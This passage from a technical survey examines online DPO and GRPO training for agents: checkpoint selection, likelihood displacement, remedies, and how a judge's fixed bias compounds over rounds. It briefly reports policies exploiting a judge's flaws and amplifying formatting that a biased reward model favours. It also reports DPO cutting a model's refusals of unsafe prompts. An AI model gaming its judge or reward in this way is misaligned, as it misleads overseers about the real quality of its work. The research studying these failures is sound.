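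Their practical sampler draws some pairs normally. In the rest, one output comes from a distribution proportional to $\pi_\theta^{3/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}$, which exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the other comes from one proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$, which halves them. After three rounds on a safety dataset, the trained model beat the starting model in 80.7% of comparisons, against 78.3% with ordinary on-policy sampling. On a second dataset the figures were 84.4% and 83.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also judged these single-turn comparisons.

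The sampler has to run both models for every token. It also provides no benefit immediately after a refresh of the reference model, because both formulas then reduce to $\pi_\theta$. It would therefore never help in a loop that refreshes the reference at every update, as the online mathematics runs do.

### What fresh pairs cost

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the compute used in three rounds of online DPO with Llama-3-8B on single-turn tasks. Their method, DOTA, selects the questions that seem most useful to the current policy.

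| Procedure | Computation ($10^{18}$ operations) | Average score, objective tests | Average score, open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate and train on all pairs | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 |
| Generate all pairs, train on the best 30% | 10.8 | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| Select 30% of the questions, then generate | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| Use a random 30% of the questions | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |

The first two rows imply that generation and judging took about 7 units and training about 13. Discarding pairs after generation saves only training, so choosing questions beforehand saves more. DOTA chooses them by grouping similar questions, sampling a few from each group, and returning to groups where the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one.

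Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that such pairs produce the largest gradients. Their formula doesn't quite show this, because the gradient depends on how fast the log-probability difference changes with the weights, which is distinct from the size of the difference. The case for the rule therefore rests on the scores. For agents, the rule would also need to correct for length, since a long chosen run has a low probability however sensible its actions are.

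Operation counts understate the delay for an agent, because its runs include waiting for web pages and tools. If every attempt must use the newest weights, one slow run can hold up a whole batch. Lambert notes that keeping training exactly on-policy slows it considerably, which is why many systems generate new samples while training on slightly older ones.

Old samples cause less trouble for DPO than for some alternatives, such as GRPO. GRPO usually corrects for them by multiplying by the ratio between new and old probabilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that these ratios can become extreme, so that a few runs dominate the update. Their method of shrinking unreliable updates matched fully synchronised training on a long tool-use task in 2.5 times less time. Moderate delays may need no such remedy. *Part II* (2025), on the ROLL Flash training system, reports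 that ordinary GRPO with delayed samples kept pace with synchronised training on mathematics. Old pairs are still less relevant for DPO, but they don't add this source of noise because its loss contains no ratio to the generator's probabilities.

In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) updated a multi-turn web agent with 3 billion parameters between tasks in a stream of 125. Whenever the agent failed, GPT-4o tried the same task, and if it succeeded, its run became the chosen one. They reset the reference model before each update. The untrained agent completed 30 tasks at the first attempt, and the agent trained with whole-run DPO completed 37.5 on average. Skipping tasks that GPT-4o would probably fail, and training only on the most informative turns, raised this to 40.5 with about half the training computation. This shows that resetting the reference model at every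 update can work on multi-turn tasks, but the chosen runs came from a stronger teacher rather than from the agent itself.

### Choosing a checkpoint without labels

Training can break down late, so the loop needs a rule for choosing which checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, to keep. If a program checks the environment's outcome, it can also score each checkpoint on held-out tasks without human labels. But at a success rate near 50%, a score from 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the highest score among many checkpoints is partly due to luck. The final score should therefore come from tasks that weren't used for selection.

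Without such a program, a common substitute is to score checkpoints on new tasks with the judge used in training. Lanchantin and colleagues chose their chat checkpoints by the reward model's score on 470 held-out prompts, adjusted for length. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, has the model generate a fresh set of questions and keeps the checkpoint that its training judge scores highest. New questions guard against memorisation, but a policy that has learned to exploit the judge's flaws would score well on them too.

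Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a way to choose a checkpoint using only unlabelled questions. Every checkpoint answers the questions, and the rule keeps the one that most often gives the most common answer. Over 60 mathematics runs, this rule beat selection by validation loss by 0.85 percentage points. Its gain over keeping the last checkpoint was 0.15 points, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.37. Selection by accuracy on labelled questions gained only 0.01 points over the last checkpoint, so labels wouldn't have helped much either.

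These were imitation runs, which rarely collapse. If an online DPO run collapsed onto one wrong answer, its late checkpoints would agree with one another, and the rule could well select one of them.

Checkpoints can also be compared using the training log, which takes little extra computation. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, score each checkpoint by the average reward in the steps just before it, counting only the small share of tasks on which the policy was least certain. They tested this with GRPO on single-turn mathematics, using models of at most about a billion parameters. After training on school mathematics, the chosen checkpoint of one model scored 20.2% on MATH-500, compared with 17.5% for its last checkpoint. For another model, the chosen checkpoint did slightly worse than the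 last one, at 20.3% compared with 21.0%. These rewards were based on correct answers. A loop without labels would instead log verdicts from a judge or a vote, which are most likely to be wrong on the uncertain tasks this method relies on.

Keeping the last checkpoint, as Wang and colleagues did in their majority-vote experiments, is therefore a reasonable default for a healthy run. Label-free signals are more useful for detecting an unhealthy one. A sudden change in output length, a steep fall in entropy, a rising share of ties or a negative log-probability gain for chosen actions would each justify going back to an earlier checkpoint. The last of these was the warning sign in Tang's customer-service agent. None of these signals would reveal a policy that is becoming steadily and confidently wrong, so even a small set of tasks with trustworthy outcomes is worth holding back.

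## Why DPO can make good outputs less likely

DPO can make the chosen output less likely even while the loss falls and the margin grows. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. The effect matters for agents because an agent's actions depend on how likely its policy makes them, and a large margin over a bad run doesn't make a good run likely.

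### How both probabilities can fall

The loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the two outputs' gains. Suppose the successful lettuce run falls from −42 to −47 in log-probability and the failed run from −40 to −60. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin rises to 1.5, as it did when the successful run gained, but the successful run is about 150 times less likely than before training.

The probabilities of all possible runs add up to 1, so other runs must have gained what these two lost. A single run of this length is so improbable that the amount is negligible, but an update that changes one run's probability also changes the probabilities of many similar runs. The shift is easier to see at a single decision, so suppose the agent is holding a warm lettuce.

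| Action | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cool the lettuce in the fridge (chosen) | 50% | 20% |
| Put the lettuce on the countertop (rejected) | 40% | 2% |
| Anything else | 10% | 78% |

The chosen action, cooling the lettuce, is now 0.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one is 0.05 times as likely. The margin is therefore $0.1 \times \log 8 = 0.21$, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.595 even though the chosen action has become less likely.

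The displacement does no harm if most of the 78% goes to other commands that also get the lettuce cooled. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse outputs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to DPO's poor record in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct. Most agent tasks also have only a few correct responses.

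### An action that nobody compared

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case with three actions and one preference pair, in which action 1 beats action 2.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reference model gives the two compared actions equal probability, so its terms cancel. With $a$ and $b$ for the policy's probabilities of actions 1 and 2, the loss is

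$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{a}{b}\right) = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. Action 3 doesn't appear in the formula, so a policy with $a = 0.1$ does as well as one with $a = 1$. PPO can't learn the policy with $a = 0.1$, because its KL penalty is infinite for any action that the reference model never takes.

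Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach by optimising a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss. The example shows that some policies minimise the DPO loss but can't be reached by PPO this way.

That second part depends on the zero in the table. A language model gives every output a nonzero probability, so any policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If $\pi$ minimises the DPO loss, this reward fits the pairs perfectly, so PPO could reach $\pi$ too if its reward model contained the right errors. Suppose the reference probabilities were 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and $\beta = 0.1$. PPO would make action 3 nine times as likely as action 1 if the reward model scored action 3 higher by 0.54. In practice, PPO has the advantage of trying action 3 during training. If the environment supplies the reward, the reward will show that the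 action fails.

The theorem also concerns which policies minimise the loss, not how training reaches them, an objection Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) raise in *3D-Properties*. A small simulation by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight possible responses, partly answers this objection. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare.

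Resampling the pairs from the current policy changes the outcome. Once the policy takes action 3 in 90% of its attempts, that action starts to appear in the pairs, and a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing both action 1 and action 3. If action 3 fails, it becomes the rejected output and loses probability. This works only if the verdict correctly marks the failure and the policy still sometimes succeeds. If action 1 had fallen to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups would contain it, and the loop would discard the others as ties.

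In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness that doesn't depend on zero probabilities. The KL penalty is the reference-weighted sum of $t \log t$ over all possible outputs, where $t$ is the ratio of an output's probability to its reference probability. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the outputs in the pairs. Since $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, this penalty is lowest when each compared output has about 37% of its reference probability. The best policy for the weaker objective cuts each of them at least that far, provided some uncompared output has a reward at least as high. With pass-or-fail rewards, any successful run outside the pairs meets that condition. Training may not end at this policy, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

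### Why the rejected output dominates

A chosen action with a probability of 90% can gain at most 0.105 in log-probability, while a rejected action can lose 5, 20 or 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.5 requires the two changes in log-probability to differ by 15, so nearly all of the difference has to come from making the rejected action less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the rejected output's probability to zero minimises the loss almost regardless of the chosen output's probability.

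Yan and colleagues express the imbalance through gradients. Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ be the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected outputs. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_r}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_c} = -\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}$$

If the chosen output has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected probability as to the chosen one. As the rejected output's probability $\pi_r$ approaches zero, the gradient for the chosen output shrinks in proportion to $\pi_r^{\beta}$, while the gradient for the rejected output grows without limit, in proportion to $\pi_r^{\beta - 1}$. Three "3D-properties" have been derived from this: a drastic drop in the rejected output's likelihood, a degradation of training into only suppressing rejected outputs, and a dispersion of probability to outputs that appear in no training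 pair.

The formula exaggerates the imbalance because training adjusts probabilities only indirectly, through scores that a softmax function converts into probabilities. A given change in score moves a tiny probability only slightly, which cancels the huge gradient. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the pushes on individual tokens' scores are similar in size for the two outputs.

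Displacement, where the chosen action becomes less likely, arises because a language model uses the same weights for everything it writes. If every action had its own freely adjustable score, a DPO step at one decision would raise the chosen action's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others alone, so the chosen action would always become more likely.

In an invented one-dimensional example, each word has a fixed number: 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". A word's score is this number times $h$, a value that the model computes from the prompt. If "No" is the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the score of "No" minus the score of "Never" is $-0.5h$, so training has to lower $h$ to increase this difference. Lowering $h$ by 1 takes 1 off the score of "No" and 1.5 off the score of "Never", which widens the gap as intended, but it also adds 1 to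 the score of "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version, in which each token has a vector instead of a number. The chosen token's probability tends to fall more when its vector is similar to the rejected token's. Probability rises most for tokens whose vectors align with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, and these tokens can mean the opposite of the chosen one.

Shared tokens cause the same problem in longer outputs. When two runs have exactly the same history, the terms for a shared action cancel. But in a failed run, the agent may search several cupboards before it takes the lettuce, and training then lowers the probability of taking the lettuce in that situation. The model represents that situation much like the one in the successful run, so taking the lettuce becomes less likely there too.

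Training against the rejected output can also do harm at points that the chosen run never reaches. When training lowers the score of an unlikely token, it raises the score of every other token in proportion to that other token's current probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and training pushes the last one down with a step size of 1. The first rises to 71%, but the second falls to 26%, even though no pair has marked it as bad. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this effect, known as squeezing, in a small model trained on dialogue. Probability gathers on outputs the model was already confident in, and both the chosen and rejected responses become less likely.

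### What happened in language models

Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Most of that probability moved to variants such as "yes", which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every case. Long answers, conflicting examples and limited model capacity can't explain these drops.

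For longer outputs, they measure similarity with what they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen output, and $H_r$ the same for the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

They ranked the pairs in a chat dataset by this score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen outputs fell. In groups with low scores, that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not usefully predict these changes.

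Pairs with a long rejected output tend to score high, because the internal vectors of different outputs nearly always point in similar directions and a longer output adds more of these vectors. This is a concern for agents, whose failed runs are often long. This effect may partly explain why Shi and colleagues' ScienceWorld agent did worse with longer rejected runs, though they didn't report how the chosen runs' probabilities changed.

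DPO can make good outputs less likely even when the model writes both responses in each pair. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the preferred one. Both were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After training, the share of training prompts that the model refused had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

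An online loop with pass-or-fail verdicts would have dropped most of these pairs as ties. A judge that must always pick a winner, like the verifier in SPORT, would keep them. The model also wrote all its responses before training, so there were no new pairs from which to detect that it had started to comply. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but that still discards most of the data, which would waste a lot of compute when each output is a whole agent run.

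In Yan and colleagues' experiments with Baichuan2-33B, the chosen outputs became less likely even in the setting that worked best. For one set of pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst by referring to a correct solution. The other sets took the chosen solution from the dataset, the rejected one from a weaker Qwen model, or both. The log-probability changes are per token, and the last two columns give the percentage of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks.

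| Chosen from | Rejected from | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Policy | Policy | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset | Policy | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Policy | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

With 2,000 test problems, differences of a point on MATH could be chance, but the drops on SuperCLUE-Math are too large for that. A fall of 0.003 per token is small, but over a 300-token solution it more than halves the probability. So a slight decline in the chosen output's probability is compatible with good training, but in Tang's customer-service agent a decline accompanied poor results.

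### When a decline is expected

Rafailov and colleagues argue in *From r to Q\** that likelihoods should fall under DPO. Their argument rests on an identity. For outputs that the reference model would write itself, the average log-probability gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\right)$$

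For outputs sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is zero before training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen outputs first and use the result as the reference model. The chosen outputs are then typical of that model, so they must lose log-probability on average. In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, the log-probability of the chosen outputs fell during DPO when the model had first been fine-tuned on them. Without that fine-tuning, it stayed above its starting level.

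Agents trained like Song and colleagues' come close to this case, because they first imitate expert runs and then train on those same runs as the chosen outputs. In an online loop, the identity constrains the chosen outputs less, because they are only the better part of what the policy generates. For example, if two outputs start at 50% each and the chosen one rises to 60% while the other falls to 40%, the average log-probability gain is −0.02, even though the chosen output has become more likely.

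Whether a decline is desirable depends on the reward. DPO's ideal policy multiplies an output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$. With rewards of 0 and 1, $Z(x)$ can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, so this policy never makes a successful run less likely. If successful runs do become less likely, training has not reached the ideal policy. With graded scores, the better of two mediocre outputs may rightly become less likely. Suppose three outputs start equally likely, with rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the training pair contains only the last two. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy cuts the probability of the chosen output, which has reward 0.5, from 33% to 2% because the output outside the pair has a higher reward.

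Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the training data in favour of extrapolated outputs, and that this could cause overfitting. Their account doesn't fully explain the drop, since Razin and colleagues also saw likelihood displacement in models that had skipped the fine-tuning stage.

### Remedies

The most common remedy adds a likelihood term, the loss used in ordinary imitation:

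$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The likelihood term now penalises any fall in the chosen output's probability, but Cho and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ is hard to choose. In each update, the gradient of the chosen output's log-probability has a total weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and 0.018 once the margin reaches 1.5, while the likelihood term contributes 1 throughout, so training is mostly imitation. In Cho and colleagues' plots of the loss, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less barely changed DPO's behaviour, and an $\alpha$ of 10 drew the policy far from the reference model.

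DPO-Positive puts a penalty inside the margin instead:

$$m = \beta\left[g(y_c) - g(y_r) - \lambda \max\left(0, -g(y_c)\right)\right]$$

The penalty applies only when the chosen output falls below its reference probability. In the lettuce example where both runs lost probability, the gains were −5 for the chosen run and −20 for the rejected run. With $\lambda = 5$, the margin drops from 1.5 to −1, which creates strong pressure to raise the chosen run's probability again. But the policy can still lower the loss by suppressing the rejected run. If the rejected run's gain falls by another 25, the margin returns to 1.5.

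Other losses limit what suppression can achieve. Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO replaces the policy's probability for the rejected output with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. With equal weights, the rejected output can contribute at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the difference in gains, however rare it becomes. In their single-pair analysis, the chosen output then never falls below half its reference probability, as long as the loss keeps falling. Pipano and colleagues replace $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, so pushing a compared output's probability below its reference value no longer reduces the penalty. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, give the chosen output its own terms in the loss, which are lowest when its probability is twice the reference value. This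 is a small increase for a long run, whose probability can easily change by a factor of thousands. These methods were designed for single responses, and their effect on agents' trajectories is unclear.

The evidence conflicts on whether repeated or online training needs such protection. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a model over several rounds on school mathematics and found that plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely. Adding a likelihood term stopped this and improved accuracy. The best model's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6%, though that gain came from the whole method, not just the likelihood term.

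*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found the opposite with agents that solve mathematics problems over several turns: adding the likelihood term made performance worse. The term did keep the chosen runs more likely. In the third round, their average log-probability was −126 with the term and −166 without it. But the rejected runs also stayed more likely, at −222 instead of −350, so the gap between the two shrank from 184 to 96. The paper attributes the worse performance to the term narrowing the policy's range of outputs. That is plausible in online training, where the chosen runs come from the policy itself and imitating them reinforces what it already does. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw no benefit from a likelihood term in online training.

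In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the loss of refusals, but filtering out similar pairs raised the refusal rate more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the likelihood of chosen outputs hardly fell with such a term, but it includes no run without the term for comparison. For an online agent, it therefore seems sensible to start by removing pairs whose two runs had the same outcome and to log the chosen runs' gain. A small likelihood term is worth testing if that gain falls steeply and the success rate falls with it.

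### A related failure in GRPO search agents

GRPO has no preference pairs, but it also lowers the probability of failed attempts, and this can make correct answers less likely after training or keep them from gaining much. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), which studied single-turn answers, calls this lazy likelihood displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that GRPO raised the model's confidence in correct answers more when it ignored all incorrect ones. The paper still advises against dropping incorrect answers entirely, because they may help exploration.

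*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, December 2025) reports the same problem in multi-turn agents. The agents answer factual questions by calling a search engine, and only the final answer earns a reward. All four models trained with plain GRPO, which had 3 or 7 billion parameters, collapsed within 300 updates. In the training run the paper examines most closely, the likelihood of correct attempts stagnated at first, then declined slowly from about update 60 while the reward was still rising. After update 120 the likelihood fell sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed.

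Much of the damage came from penalising good actions in failed runs. By update 140, about 60% of the failed runs began with a search that found the same documents as a successful run. GRPO gives every token in a run the same weight, so it penalised these good searches along with the wrong answers. The first search became steadily less likely, until the agent began to produce meaningless tokens. As correct runs became less likely, each further update did more harm. To test this, Deng and colleagues applied a single update to versions of the policy saved from updates 120 to 140, and it made correct runs less likely on more than half the questions.

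The policy's entropy rose sharply before the collapse, while its response length and share of valid searches hardly changed. A developer who watches only for falling entropy or changing length would miss this failure.

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an action in a successful run becomes less likely, and applies it only to the tokens responsible. A weak penalty delayed the collapse by about 20 updates, and a stronger one prevented it. Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 33.6% with plain GRPO to 44.1% with LLDS for the 3B instruction-tuned model, and from 39.6% to 48.3% for the 7B one. If anything, the comparison favours plain GRPO, because the GRPO figures come from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

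Online DPO on whole runs also penalises the good actions in failed runs, although Deng and colleagues didn't test DPO. Training on pairs of actions taken from the same state avoids this particular problem, because the loss then leaves out the earlier actions that both runs share, such as a good first search.

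## How repeated rounds lose or corrupt their signal

Likelihood displacement can appear within a single round of training, but other failures take several rounds to develop because each round's preference pairs come from the model trained in the previous round. As the policy improves, its outputs offer less contrast to learn from, and any habit that the judge rewards becomes more common in the next batch. The evidence for these failures comes almost entirely from single-turn chat and mathematics.

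### Chosen and rejected outputs grow alike

When a policy improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured this by rerunning the self-rewarding method with Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini scored each round's chosen and rejected answers, so changes in the model's own judging couldn't distort the comparison. Over four rounds, the gap between the two scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

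The paper argues that DPO then runs out of gradient. Let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be the internal vectors behind the chosen and rejected answers. If the gradient of the log-probability changes smoothly with these vectors, then

$$\left\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \right\rVert \le C\, \lVert h_c - h_r \rVert$$

where $C$ depends on the pair. The left side is the part of the DPO gradient that sets its direction. The other factors, $\beta$ and $\sigma(-m)$, can't grow to compensate, so the update vanishes as the two vectors meet.

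The signal weakened in the experiment, but the self-rewarding model's win rate still rose every round, from 11.0% to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. Smaller gradients alone may do little harm, because the Adam optimiser rescales them unless they become as small as its $\epsilon$. Verdict errors are probably the bigger problem. As the quality gap between the two answers closes, their ranking becomes closer to random, and more of each update is noise.

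The proposed remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, widens the gap from both ends:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one, so it can come from the initial model.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary, further-trained copy of the current model.
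4. The copy writes seven more answers. If its best one outscores the chosen answer, it replaces it.
5. DPO then trains the current model, not the copy, on the improved pairs.

Each round trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of this with four ordinary ones.

| Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Rounds | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 5.96% | 8.73% |
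| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% |
| With rejected answers from the initial model | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% |
| With the further-trained copy as well | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% |

Using the initial model's bad answers accounts for nearly all of the gain in win rate. The benefit varies a lot between models. The win rate rose from 18.1% to 35.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 32.9% to 33.7% with Llama-3.1-70B.

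Reusing rejected answers from earlier rounds brings back a weakness of offline data, because the answers can show mistakes the agent no longer makes. For example, once an agent always cools the lettuce in the fridge, it learns little from comparing its latest success with an early run that skipped that step.

Similar outputs become a problem for agents when they also stop differing in quality. Two lettuce runs that differ only in the fridge command are nearly identical, yet comparing them shows exactly which action matters. If the difference in quality disappears, an operator would first see the judge's score gap narrowing, possibly while benchmark results still improve. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gap within a pair is always 1, so the first sign would be a growing share of tasks on which every attempt gets the same result.

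### Can the gradient be both too small and too large?

*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found that self-generated pairs are alike, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The study compared answers written by Mistral-7B with answers from UltraFeedback, which other models wrote, and used Mistral-7B to compute all the log-probabilities.

| Source of the pair | Text similarity | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected |
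|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 0.64 | −361.5 | −461.1 |
| The policy itself | 0.86 | −107.8 | −110.4 |

They hypothesise that forcing a model to separate two such similar and probable answers makes the gradient too large, which leads to long, less informative answers.

This is hard to accept as a claim about raw size. If the two answers' gradients each have length 1, their difference has length 1 when their cosine similarity is 0.5, but only 0.14 when it is 0.99. *Gradient-Gated DPO* notes that the two gradients often overlap anyway, because both answers share a prompt and a vocabulary. High probabilities also shrink the gradient, because raising a token's score increases its log-probability at a rate of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. At the average log-probability per token, this rate is about 0.24 for the policy's own chosen answers and 0.68 for those from other models.

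A small gradient can still be larger than the evidence justifies. Just after a refresh of the reference model, every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, however close the verdict was. If the true rewards differ by 0.1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the better answer will win 52.5% of comparisons. A loss with that probability as its target would have a weight of $0.525 - 0.5 = 0.025$. DPO treats the verdict as certain, so its weight is 20 times as large. If the rewards differ by 3, DPO's weight is only about 10% larger than that of the loss with the matching target.

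The two claims are therefore compatible if "too large" means too large relative to the difference in quality. As the answers become more similar, the update shrinks more slowly than the evidence for it. Arnesen and colleagues' loss for training debaters avoids these oversized updates because its target probability depends on the reward difference.

This may also explain why answers get longer. When two answers are about equally good, differences in content favour the longer one as often as the shorter one and mostly cancel out over many pairs, but a slight preference for length favours the longer one every time, so its effect remains.

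### Lengthening answers and the AIPO loss

Training on self-generated pairs made answers longer even in a single round. With the same reward model ranking the answers, replacing UltraFeedback's answers with the policy's own increased the trained model's average answer length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Its win rate rose from 16.4% to 25.2%, but its length-corrected win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%. Further rounds made the answers even longer.

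AIPO changes the margin. Let $s_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. DPO's margin is $\beta(s_\theta - s_{\text{ref}})$, and AIPO replaces it with

$$m = \beta\left[s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\, s_{\text{ref}}\right], \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The full loss also includes a likelihood term for the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens.

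At the start of a round $s_\theta = s_{\text{ref}}$, so the gradient weight is $\sigma(\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}})$ instead of one half. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a pair gets a weight of 0.73 if the chosen answer's log-probability under the reference model is 20 higher than the rejected answer's, and 0.27 if it is 20 lower. Long answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so this tends to give more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won. But it also gives more weight to verdicts that match the model's existing ranking of the two answers, including wrong verdicts.

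With Llama-3-8B, AIPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 46.2% with answers averaging 1,977 characters. SPPO, another iterative method, reached 38.8% with an average of 2,066 characters. Length control was less successful with Mistral-7B, where AIPO's answers averaged 2,423 characters and SPPO's 2,163. A separate reward model judged the answers, so these results don't show how the loss would work if the policy judged its own.

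Operators can catch a drift toward longer outputs before the policy changes by comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected outputs. If the chosen ones are consistently longer, the next update will probably make the policy's outputs longer.

### How a judge's fixed bias compounds

Suppose a judge gives every answer with bold text an extra 0.1 in reward, whatever the content, and 1% of the policy's answers contain bold text. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and let each round train to convergence before the reference model refreshes. Under the formula for DPO's ideal policy, each round then multiplies the odds of bold text by $e^{0.1/0.1} \approx 2.7$. The figures below apply that formula to these invented numbers.

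| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with bold text, biased judge | 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| Answers with bold text, random errors only | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the second row, the judge's errors are unrelated to bold text, so they favour it as often as they count against it. The biased judge makes the same small error every round, and each time the reference model is refreshed, the next round starts from the already shifted model. In the first few rounds, an operator could easily mistake the change for chance.

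Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Lists to Emojis* by deliberately biasing a reward model. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from its training data, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer won (0.7% for bold text and 1.4% for lists). When two answers differed only in their use of bold text, the reward model preferred the bold version 83% of the time.

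They then trained a Llama-3-8B model on 60,000 prompts. Offline DPO used all the prompts at once, while iterative DPO used 20,000 in each of three rounds and updated the reference model between rounds.

| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
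| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

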